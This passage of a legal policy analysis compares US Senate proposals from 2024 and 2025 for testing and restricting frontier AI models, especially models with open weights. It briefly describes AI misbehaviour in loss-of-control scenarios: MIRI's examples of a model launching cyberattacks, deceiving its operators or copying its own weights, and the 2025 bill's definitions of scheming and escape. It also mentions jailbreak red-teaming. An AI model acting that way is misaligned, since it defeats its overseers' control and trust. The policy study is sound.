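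The first candidate was a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. A similar body for AI would bring together the departments that know about weapons and let them share secret information. It would still need someone to run the tests, and departments with different priorities can take a long time to agree. The model fits open weights badly in one respect, because nobody can reverse the publication of weights, whereas CFIUS can review a completed purchase and the president can order the buyer to sell.

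The Commerce Department could have used two of its agencies for oversight. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods, and the executive order had already told it to write guidance on evaluating AI for cyber and biological harms. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether companies may export sensitive technology, and its decisions often depend on the customer, which is close to what a tiered licence requires. PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say* quoted Nicholas Reese of New York University as saying that Commerce and NIST were not set up as oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. He was right about NIST, but the export bureau already grants licences and punishes people who ignore them. The department's greater weakness was that it would have had to rely on others for most of its knowledge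 of weapons.

The Department of Energy had that knowledge. It oversees the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and has long experience with classified information, which evaluators need to tell whether a model has revealed a real secret about a bomb or made something up. The department also has powerful computers, and under the executive order it was developing tools to assess whether a model's outputs could lead to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. But its expertise is deepest on nuclear weapons, and much of the evidence in the senators' letter concerned biology. It also had less experience than the export bureau in deciding what private companies may sell and to whom.

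Congress could instead create a new agency, on the grounds that no existing agency fits these risks. A new agency could hire staff specifically for this work and would have no older mission to protect. But it would start with no laboratories, no cleared staff and no experience assessing weapons, so it would rely heavily on borrowed experts for its early decisions. Reese called this option "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence agencies. He preferred the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which the senators had not listed.

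The choice of agency could have affected how often open models got a licence. An energy or security official is responsible for preventing the spread of weapons, and would probably refuse a licence when in doubt. Commerce is also responsible for helping American industry, and one of its agencies, NTIA, endorsed open weights that July.

### The responses

The senators asked for comments by email to Romney's office by 17 May. There was no public docket, so most of the public responses are those their writers chose to publish.

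The most detailed response came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with people misusing models. MIRI wanted it to also cover loss of control, meaning harm from a model's own behaviour even when its user means well. Its examples included a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, deceives the people operating it or copies its own weights to another computer.

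Adding this risk would have required the senators to change more than the list. A model that misbehaves on its own could do harm during training or internal testing, before its developer applies for a licence. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations during development as well as before release, and for security standards designed to prevent the model from escaping as well as being stolen. It admitted that testing for loss of control was even harder than testing for misuse. Evaluators can test for misuse by asking experts for the most dangerous tasks and checking whether the model helps with them, but to test for loss of control they have to find out everything the model can do.

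MIRI also wanted the compute threshold to fall over time. It cited research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in April 2024 would need about 1.25×10^25 two years later, well below a fixed threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* assumes that the threshold will rise instead. A falling threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep covering equally dangerous models, though it would gradually bring in smaller developers, whom the senators had promised not to shut out. A rising one makes sense if the aim is to exempt those developers, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as those first covered. The framework says only that someone would re-evaluate the figure.

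MIRI said that evaluators should treat a model as if it had no safety fine-tuning whenever its developer intends to publish the weights. This rule would have closed the gap that could let the example model into the lowest tier. MIRI also wanted outside auditors, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework".

AdvaMed, a medical technology trade association, also replied on behalf of companies that make scanners and other imaging equipment. It supported the framework and asked the senators to keep it limited to frontier models, because medical devices rely on other kinds of AI (AdvaMed, 2024). Its support is weak evidence of what AI developers thought, since it expected the rules not to apply to its members.

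No response from an open-source group appears to be public. The closest is IBM's position, which vice president Chris Padilla explained to reporters that June. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), IBM opposed licensing and argued that a large community examining open models would find dangers that a single company might miss. Padilla compared this to Linux, the open-source operating system. The comparison works for flaws that users want to fix, but not for the example model, because someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the version that provides it. IBM's alternative was to make developers and users liable in court for the harm they cause, which would give developers a reason to be careful but still let them decide whether to publish.

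The working group published its own roadmap on 15 May, two days before the senators' deadline (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). In June, Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. His group introduced a bill in December, which Moran said reflected feedback from across the tech industry. The bill provided for a new office in the Commerce Department, a 90-day review and a presumption that the government would approve each model (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

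## The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024

On 19 December 2024 Romney's group turned its framework into a bill, S. 5616, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, as a fifth sponsor. The bill kept the framework's narrow scope and added radiological weapons, but it replaced the licence with a review. A developer would test its own model and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department, and could release the model unless that office prohibited it.

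The bill dropped the framework's tier for open-source release and its requirement to notify the government before training began. The bill's effect on open weights depends heavily on whether a prohibition had to come before the release or could come after it.

### Models, developers and hosts

The U.S. Senate's published text sets three conditions for a covered model. Its training must have used more than 10^26 operations. It must be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It must also be "accessible to users in the United States".

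The third condition is new. Read literally, it would keep the duty to test covered models before release from ever applying, because an unreleased model is not accessible to the public and so is not yet a covered model. A court would almost certainly avoid that result, perhaps by counting the developer's own staff as users or by reading "is accessible" as "will be accessible". The senators probably just wanted to exempt models offered only abroad. That exemption would hardly matter for open weights, because people in the United States can download files from almost anywhere.

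At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes to this definition based on what models could do by then. Only Congress could have made those changes, so the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until a new law changed it.

The bill defines a developer as any individual or company that "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. This settles a question that the framework had left open. A graduate student who downloaded a covered model and fine-tuned it on chemistry papers would become a developer with the same duties as the company that trained it. She would have to follow the government's standards for red-teaming and for protecting weights from theft, report to the Commerce Department on both, and test the model again before sharing her version. The bill has no exemption for small developers, only a statement without legal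 force that new requirements should "not bar new entrants".

The broad definition does stop people from retraining a cleared open model and publishing the result without a test. The senators could have done that without including the student, for instance by limiting the definition to fine-tuning that removes safeguards or adds knowledge about weapons.

The definition of "deploy" depends on access outside the developer's custody, so publishing weights is the clearest case. A chatbot is slightly less clear, because users get answers while the model stays in the developer's custody. A court would probably treat launching a chatbot as a release, but a closed developer could have argued that the model never left its custody, an argument unavailable to open developers.

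The definition covers only acts by a developer, which leaves a gap for foreign models. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model above the threshold and posts the weights. The company is a developer, and nothing in the bill exempts foreigners, so it would have to test the model and notify the Commerce Department. American officials could do little if it didn't comply. An American website that then offered the weights for download would have no duty to test the model or notify anyone. The site did not train, fine-tune or create the model, so it is not a developer, and offering the file is not deployment. An American cloud company that ran the unmodified model for paying customers would also have no such duty, but many companies fine-tune a model first, which would make them developers. Compressing the weights to fit on smaller computers is a borderline case, since it may involve no training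 but could arguably "create" a new model.

Even a prohibition would not clearly bind the website, because the bill forbids people to "deploy" a prohibited model, and hosting a model is not deploying it. Likewise, if an American developer published a model's weights and the government later banned the model, other sites could apparently keep their copies up. A host that helped the developer defy a ban might be guilty of aiding a crime under general federal law, but a host that copied the file before the ban probably would not be.

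### The AI Safety Review Office

The framework had offered Congress four options for an oversight body, and the bill combined two of them. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department and required it to work with eight other agencies, including the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Security Agency. Each of the eight would have lent the Office at least one employee for at least a year.

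An Under Secretary, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have led the Office. The bill required the Under Secretary to have experience in national security but did not require experience in AI. The staff would collectively have needed expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The list omitted chemistry, although chemical weapons were one of the five risks the Office would have judged, so the Under Secretary would have had to add that expertise.

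The sponsors' press release compares the reviews to those of CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments. The bill does not make this comparison, although MeriTalk reported that it does. The comparison is rather loose, because several departments decide together in CFIUS whether to clear a purchase, whereas the Under Secretary would have consulted other agencies as seemed appropriate and then decided alone. That would have made decisions faster and given one political appointee the power to keep a model off the market.

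The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) described the Office as a team of 50 technical experts. In the bill, 50 is the most people the Office could hire outside the usual civil service rules on appointments and pay, and the bill sets no total for its staff. The exemption from those rules would have helped the Office compete with AI companies for recruits. The bill authorised $50 million without naming a year, and Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

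The bill would have required the Office to open within 180 days of enactment and given the Under Secretary a year to write the test, the red-teaming standards and the regulations. Developers would have had no official test to run until then, so the bill could have done nothing about a dangerous open model released in its first year.

### Baseline risk and the take-home test

The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test", according to Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The Office created by the bill would design the test, and the developer would run it and return the results. The Under Secretary could then demand any further materials needed for a review. These might include the weights, which would let the Office run its own tests, though the bill does not require it to.

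The test would have to measure whether a model could produce outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks "in a manner that is increased compared to baseline risk". The Under Secretary would set the baseline, which is what a person could do without access to a covered model.

In a hypothetical test, the Office gives 200 people with some college biology a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as making a pathogen. Half of them can use textbooks and the internet, and 10 of those 100 succeed. The other half can also use the example model, and 40 succeed. The model has raised the success rate by 30 percentage points from a baseline of 10%.

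The first group may also use AI models that are not covered. Suppose someone has published a good model trained with 0.9×10^26 operations, just under the threshold, and 35 of the first group succeed with its help. The example model now adds only 5, and its developer can argue that banning it would achieve very little. If the published model had instead used slightly more than 10^26 operations, it would be a covered model, so the baseline would exclude it and the example model would still add 30. The risk of a biological attack is almost the same in both cases, because people can already get most of the help from a free download.

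Ignoring covered models makes some sense. If they counted, one dangerous release would raise the baseline for everyone, and later developers could publish equally dangerous models on the grounds that the harm was already done. But ignoring them also means the Office could ban a model whose release would make no practical difference.

The bill also lets the Under Secretary decide how large an increase in ability counts as a risk, and whose ability to measure. An experienced virologist might succeed at the task without any help, and someone who had never been in a laboratory might fail even with the model, so testing either one could make a dangerous model look harmless.

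A model that exceeded the baseline could still pass. The Office would use a standard rubric to judge whether the model had "sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs, and the Under Secretary could prohibit it only if the risks were "insufficiently mitigated". Users of open weights can remove many safeguards, and the bill does not specify whether the Office should consider this.

The Office could not require tests for anything beyond the five risks. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) had asked the senators to also cover loss of control, but they responded only with a biennial study of new risks from advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, nevertheless welcomed the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential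 Risks*). The Office would have dealt with a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, only if the model also helped with weapons or cyberattacks.

### The example model from notice to ban

Suppose the bill had become law on 1 January 2025 and the Office had published its test and regulations on the last permitted day, 1 January 2026. The example model's developer spends two months on the test and learns that the model gives real help with a biological weapon. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, and on 2 March it sends the Office its results and a written notice that it intends to publish the weights.

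The Office accepts the notice on 4 March, which starts a 90-day period in which the Under Secretary may review the model but does not have to. Any review must finish by 1 June, and the developer must hear the result within five days. A prohibition is valid only if the Under Secretary sends it within those five days, in this case by 6 June.

If the Under Secretary decides the refusals are too easy to remove and prohibits the model, the developer is entitled to an explanation and any technical feedback the Under Secretary thinks appropriate. The developer can then ask for a second review, for example after removing the virology papers from its training data and retraining the model. The Under Secretary must put this review ahead of other work and finish it within another 90 days.

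The developer can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. An appeal filed on 5 October would end by 3 January 2027, ten months after the first notice. The bill does not mention judicial review, but American law generally allows people to challenge an agency's final decision in court.

The example model would therefore have faced a real risk of a ban. Under the framework, the overseer could instead have licensed it for vetted customers. The bill mentions no such option, but the developer could have offered the model through its own servers, with filters and monitoring, and argued that this reduced the risk enough.

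The bill ties the test to the model and does not require the notice to describe how people will access it. A developer could get clearance for a hosted service, publish the weights a year later and claim that the government had already reviewed the model. The Office could answer that publishing weights is a new deployment that needs a new notice, but it would have been wise to put that in the regulations.

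### The missing standstill

The dates above assume that the developer waits for an answer, but the bill does not expressly require this. Anyone seeking to deploy a covered model must run the test and notify the Under Secretary of the findings. The developer of the example model has done both by the evening of 2 March. The bill also forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but on 3 March the Under Secretary has not prohibited this one. On a plain reading, the developer could publish the weights that day without breaking any rule.

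A ban on 6 June would then require it to take down its own copy. Thousands of people might have downloaded the file in the previous three months, and the ban would not apply to them or to the sites that had copied it.

The sponsors seem to have believed that developers would wait for the review before deploying. The bill calls the procedure a "pre-deployment review", and in their press release the sponsors promised the Under Secretary a "90-day window". FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to provide that window. A judge might accept that a review before deployment makes no sense if deployment can happen first. But judges are reluctant to read an unwritten duty into a law that, like this bill, can send people to prison.

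Regulation could have partly fixed this problem. The bill let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the duties to test and notify, and a rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would have created a waiting period in practice. But the Secretary would not have had to issue such a rule, and a developer could have sued on the grounds that Congress had never authorised a waiting period. The bill also let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce its requirements, but the developer would not have been violating any of them during the review.

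The sponsors may have carried the omission over from CFIUS, which can often let a purchase go ahead during its review because the president can reverse it later. An open-source release can't be reversed that way, so a bill that expressly covered it needed to require developers to wait.

### The penalties

Under the bill, only someone who knowingly deployed a model that the Under Secretary had already prohibited could be imprisoned. Every other violation carried a fine of up to $1 million a day, with no minimum and regardless of intent. FedScoop's summary, that developers who did not comply would face criminal and civil penalties, makes the criminal penalties sound broader than they were.

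The bill gave developers an incentive to release a dangerous model without testing or reporting it. The Under Secretary could start a first review only after receiving a notice, and could prohibit a model only after a review. The only crime was defying a prohibition, which could bring ten years in prison. A developer who put the weights online without testing the model or sending a notice therefore risked only a fine and a court order.

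The fine could still have been large, because failing to run a test would have been a violation that continued until the developer ran it. A year's delay could have cost up to $365 million. A big company would have taken that seriously, but an anonymous group of volunteers might not have, and a single developer with few assets could not have paid even a small part of it.

### Supporters and critics

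Romney offered the bill as "a starting point for discussion" for the next Congress and the incoming administration. The Center for AI Policy also thought it had come too late to pass but called it a blueprint for 2025. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said Congress could not leave the subject until the last minute, as it does with government funding.

The Center for AI Policy claimed that the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". The burden would have been modest for companies that train models above the threshold, since they already test their models and 90 days is a fraction of the time they spend developing one, but it could have been prohibitive for people who fine-tune covered models. Without a standstill, the bill would also have provided much less security for open weights, where the country would have needed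 it most.

Supporters also praised the bill's "presumption of approval", a phrase from the sponsors' press release that does not appear in the bill. The bill's default is that a developer needs no approval, and the Under Secretary must find an insufficiently mitigated risk before stopping a release. This favors developers, but a true presumption would also have specified how strong the evidence for a ban had to be.

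The bill lasted only fifteen days and seems to have drawn no detailed public criticism, but critics would probably have repeated earlier objections to licensing. After Altman's testimony in 2023, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued that requiring licences to build AI products would hinder innovation, burden smaller competitors with compliance costs and help China catch up. The bill avoided some of these objections by requiring no permission to train or release a model. The complaint about compliance costs still applies to its treatment of fine-tuning.

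The argument about China is harder to dismiss. A 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner warned that licensing and publication restrictions would make American open models much harder to release without eliminating open AI. The bill would have had that effect to some degree, because an American developer would have had to test its model and risk a ban, while an American website could have offered an unmodified Chinese model untested. Covering hosts would have made the rules more even, but it would also have required every site that stores models to check files it did not make and might not be able to test.

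### Is publishing weights free speech?

A developer facing a ban could also have challenged it in court as a violation of its right to free speech. Courts presume that the First Amendment forbids prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. If weights are speech, a ban on publishing them is a prior restraint, and the government would have needed an exceptional justification.

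The case most often cited for this view is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version that people write and read. Export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding, but other judges and many programmers still rely on its reasoning.

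The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla used this line of cases in early 2024 to warn the government that controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He pointed out that weights are a list of billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read. People publish them so that computers can run them. Bernstein's source code could also run on a computer, but other cryptographers could read it and learn from it.

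Rozenshtein allowed for exceptions. A ban might interfere with the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would, though most people use AI through a company's servers and don't need the weights. Someone might also publish weights to protest regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but he thought the government would win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more than necessary. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reached a similar conclusion and described releasing weights as conduct rather than speech.

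The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since moved in the same direction, holding in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code (Krause, 2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, had challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to people without a gun manufacturer's licence. Under the ruling, whether the First Amendment covers a particular file depends on what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. The court did not decide whether the company's gun files are covered, because the complaint did not explain what the files were or how people used them.

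Openly published weights would probably do badly on most of these points. They are closer to the machine-readable form of a program than to source code, and their main use is to make a computer do something. The developer's best reply is that some people study weights, including researchers trying to work out how a model represents information. A laboratory that published a model so that other scientists could examine it would have a claim something like Bernstein's. The bill would not have restricted papers or training code, which are what researchers mostly use to explain their ideas to each other.

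The law is not settled. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit's test conflicts with rulings by other appeals courts. The Sixth Circuit, for instance, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code in general. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). At the start of December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

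Calling weights functional also does not fully answer the objection, because the bill judged models by their outputs, and a language model's outputs are mostly words. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, partly because the program worked without anyone having to understand it. A model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself is similar. But a model that explains how to grow a pathogen does harm only if a person reads the explanation and acts on it. The developer could argue that the government was banning the weights because of the information people would get from them, which makes a ban based on biological risk harder to defend in court than one based on cyber risk.

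The government would reply that the danger is extreme and the ban narrow, and the narrowness would help its case. The Cato Institute worried that broad duties in a later AI bill would push developers to suppress lawful speech, and suggested limiting those duties to a list of catastrophic harms. The 2024 bill already limited its tests to five such harms. The government could also cite some precedent for blocking the publication of dangerous technical information. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, though the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

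If a court had treated weights as speech, it would probably have struck down the bill because of its procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and must go to court itself to stop a film, and that the court must rule promptly. The Ninth Circuit panel applied the same rules to Bernstein's licence. Under the 2024 bill, a developer might have waited 90 days for a first decision and another 90 for an appeal within the Commerce Department, and then had to file the lawsuit itself. Adding a standstill would have made the bill better at controlling open weights but easier to attack as a prior restraint. A shorter standstill that the government had to persuade a judge to extend would have been easier to defend.

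## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the last of the four proposals, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, almost nine months after the Romney group's bill expired. S. 2938 would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but a bad result would not stop a release. It does not include the licence the two senators wanted in 2023, or the power to prohibit a model, which the 2024 bill would have given the Commerce Department.

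Much of the press overstated the bill, which does not provide for any approval of models. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* reported that developers would have to submit information about their models "for testing and approval", and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* wrote of "pre-market approvals". MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive commentary, was closer to the text in describing a duty to disclose information before deployment.

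### Models and developers above the threshold

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Hawley and Blumenthal left out the Romney group's condition about a model's purpose, so their bill covers a weather-forecasting system trained above that threshold as well as the example model. It has no lower threshold for biological models.

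The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which takes the same steps as passing a law. Biometric Update saw this as a way to keep the threshold up to date as training becomes more efficient. The process would be slow because the bill sets no deadline for Congress to vote on a proposal.

A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. This would probably cover someone who gives weights away, even if they argued that a free download is not commerce, because the bill's definition of "deploy" expressly includes open-source release and many businesses use free models.

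The word "substantially" probably exempts people who make only light adjustments to an open model. The 2024 bill would have treated a graduate student as a developer if she did any fine-tuning of a covered model. If she retrained the model heavily on chemistry papers, this bill would still require her to join the programme before sharing the result, and the department could ask her for the training data. She would have the chemistry papers but not the original developer's data, which companies that publish weights often withhold. The bill makes no exception for requests that a developer cannot meet, although a sensible official would not make such a request.

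A website that hosts other people's models does not own them in the usual sense, so the gap that the 2024 bill left for American copies of foreign models would mostly remain.

### The condition for release

Every developer would have to "participate in the program" and provide, on request, the materials and information needed to carry it out. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. The bill would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance" with both duties.

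Release therefore depends on what the developer has done, not on how the model behaves. The bill sets no standard for models to meet, and it does not let the department refuse one that tests badly. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that a system could not be released until its developer had shown that the product complied, which wrongly implies that the bill sets a standard for products.

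The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and does not require developers to announce a planned release. Senator Hawley's office promised in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would submit product information before deploying, but under the bill they would have to do so only if the department asked. The bill does not define "participate", which could mean signing up or staying until the department has finished testing.

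The senators left out a pass mark because the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress test data on which to base later rules. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) quotes a description of the bill that promised oversight that would "better inform and protect the public". In 2023 Amodei had told the same two senators that the science of testing models was in its infancy. A pass mark written into law before anyone could measure the danger reliably might have blocked harmless models and let dangerous ones through. The drawback of waiting for better evidence is that developers could go on publishing weights in the meantime.

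The fine for breaking either the duties or the ban would be at least $1 million a day, the same figure the 2024 bill had set as a maximum. This minimum would be hardest on individuals, since a judge could not lower it for the student who posted her chemistry model without joining. The 2025 bill has no prison sentences and does not let the department order a model offline.

This gives a rich developer a way round the programme. It could publish the weights, join a week later and argue that it owed seven days of fines, or $7 million. The bill sets no maximum fine, so a court could impose far more, but the department would still be testing a model whose weights anyone could already have.

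The bill's dates also do not quite fit together. The ban would apply from the day the bill became law, but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. On a strict reading, nobody could release a model above the threshold until there was a programme to join. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, while the ban has no end date. The sponsors could have addressed this with one more sentence, although a court would probably not punish a developer for failing to join a programme that did not exist.

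### The example model after a bad result

Suppose the bill had become law on 1 January 2026 and the department had opened the programme on 1 April, the last permitted day. The example model's developer joins in May. On 1 June the department asks for the code, weights and training data, and the developer delivers them all by 15 June.

The programme's tests must be at least as demanding as the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) expected in the real world. Its red teams must have expertise comparable to sophisticated attackers'. They get past the model's refusals and confirm that it can give real help with a biological weapon. On 20 July the department sends the developer the formal report that the bill requires, which sets out the risk and recommends keeping the weights private.

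The developer publishes the weights on 21 July. It has joined the programme and answered every request, so it has broken no rule and owes nothing. If "participate" means only signing up and cooperating, it could have published them on 16 June, before the red teams had finished.

Under the 2024 bill, the Under Secretary could have prohibited this model, though perhaps only after the weights were online. The 2025 bill would have produced better evidence, because government experts would have run the tests, which the 2024 bill left to the developer, but nobody could have used that evidence to stop the release.

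The report might still persuade the developer not to publish the weights. A company that published them despite a written government warning would struggle to defend itself in court if someone then used the model in an attack. Its investors and insurers might object too. But this pressure depends on people knowing about the warning, and the bill requires the department to send its report only to the participants. Some of the testing would also be classified, so the public might never learn what the department found.

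### Dean Ball's "veto point"

Reason quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, as calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The power to demand information could work like a veto, though the bill does not use that word.

A developer cannot deploy a model until it has complied with every outstanding request for materials. The bill's list of materials is open-ended and does not limit how many requests the department can make. An official who wanted to hold back the example model could ask for the training data, which might run to trillions of words, then for records of how the developer filtered it, then for every earlier version of the weights. Each request might take weeks to answer, and releasing the model in the meantime would cost at least $1 million a day.

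Patrick Coyle, who writes about security at chemical plants, reached a similar conclusion in *Review* (Coyle, 2025). He accepted that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory oversight of developers or their systems, but thought that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would still amount to regulation. He also thought it was certain to grow into an active regulatory effort, because nothing in the bill forbids one. The department could, for example, issue a rule defining participation as completing every test. Since the bill provides no new money, a short-staffed programme might then take a year to test each model, and developers would have to wait.

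This power has limits. The department could request only materials "necessary to carry out the program", and a developer could ask a judge to throw out a request that served only to delay the developer. Since 2024, American courts have no longer had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a court might reject the department's reading of "participate".

The power is also weaker against open weights than against a chatbot. A company that runs a chatbot provides access to its model every day, so the department could make a request at any time and the company would have to answer it or stop the service. A developer who publishes weights needs to comply only on the day of release, and could post them if the department had no request outstanding. Later requests could lead to fines but could not bring the weights back. The department might not know that a release was coming.

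Ball was therefore right that the bill gives officials leverage, but "veto" overstates what they could do about open models. His strongest criticism is that this leverage has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. A Secretary of Energy could use paperwork to delay a harmless model from a company they disliked, or let the example model through without questions because they favoured open release.

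### Guarding what developers hand over

Coyle also objected that the bill does not stop the department from sharing what it collects, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. He was right about the bill, but other laws provide some protection. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and classified information, and a federal employee who leaks trade secrets can go to prison.

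Theft is a more serious worry, because a second copy of a company's weights gives thieves another target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticised a later draft that would impose the same duty. It pointed out that attackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and that in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

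A developer that plans to publish its weights has less to lose from such a theft, though it might still want to protect its code and training data, which it may not intend to publish. If the developer decided to keep a dangerous model private because of the department's tests, a thief could undo that decision by stealing the department's copy. The bill does not say how the department must guard what it receives.

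### Adverse incidents without CBRN weapons

The programme would measure how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill counts any of these:

- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system escapes or defies human direction;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the U.S. government will weaponize the system;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
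- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
- scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for instance by hiding what it can do;
- an attempt at any of the above.

The words "chemical", "biological", "radiological", "nuclear" and "cyber" do not appear in the bill, though the two 2024 proposals focused almost entirely on these risks. The example model would therefore have to fit under weaponization. A terrorist group using it to grow a pathogen fits easily, but someone who wanted to poison his relatives and had no political motive might not count as an "adversary". This should not matter much in practice, because a test of whether the model can help with a pathogen gives the same result whoever the user is. But nothing in the bill clearly requires biological testing, which leaves room for a Secretary to skip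 it.

Other parts of the list are very broad. The bill's definition of loss of control has seven alternatives, one of which is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 300 words after its operator has limited it to 200 has caused an adverse incident. The department would therefore have to decide which failures deserved attention. MIRI had complained that the 2024 framework ignored loss of control, and its commentary praised this bill for covering it.

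It is odd to test for harm to labour markets before release, because the model has not yet displaced any workers. The department could measure which tasks the model does well and try to forecast the effect on employment, but the forecast would depend more on economics than on red-team findings.

The bill does not require anyone to report actual incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, has argued that testing before deployment is not enough and that Congress should add a system for reporting harms afterwards. Such a system would help most with hosted models, because their developers can see how people use them.

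In its commentary, MIRI regretted that the bill does not require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. However, the bill's definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the department could arguably demand information from the start. But it would first have to find out about the training, and the bill does not require anyone to report it.

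### The plan for permanent rules

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and then update it every year. The plan would have to include recommendations for "licensing requirements", standards, certification procedures and a structure for regulation. The Secretary would also have to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and state whether the work needs more money or a new agency.

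The bill therefore keeps the licence from the senators' 2023 framework as something the Secretary must recommend. A Secretary who opposed licensing could meet the requirement by recommending a very light licence, and Congress could ignore the plan. The first edition of the plan would also be based on little evidence. If the department took the full 90 days to open the programme, it would have at most 270 days of testing to draw on, covering only the models that developers had submitted in that time.

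The bill would also require the programme to prepare options in case "artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". It defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially alter itself in ways that escape human control. The department would have to include "potential nationalization" among the options.

The department could only propose nationalization, and the nationalization clause is about superintelligence, not the much wider list of adverse incidents. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* wrongly claimed that the department could nationalize a company's technology if it thought adverse incidents were likely enough. An earlier Reason article had correctly described nationalization as something the department could recommend. The government would need further authority from Congress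 to take over a company. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills without such authority in 1952, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

### Why the Department of Energy

The bill gives no reason for placing the programme in the Department of Energy. The department was one of four candidates in the 2024 framework, and its supercomputers and its experience with nuclear secrets are the obvious attractions. Senators had already tried to give the department a large AI programme.

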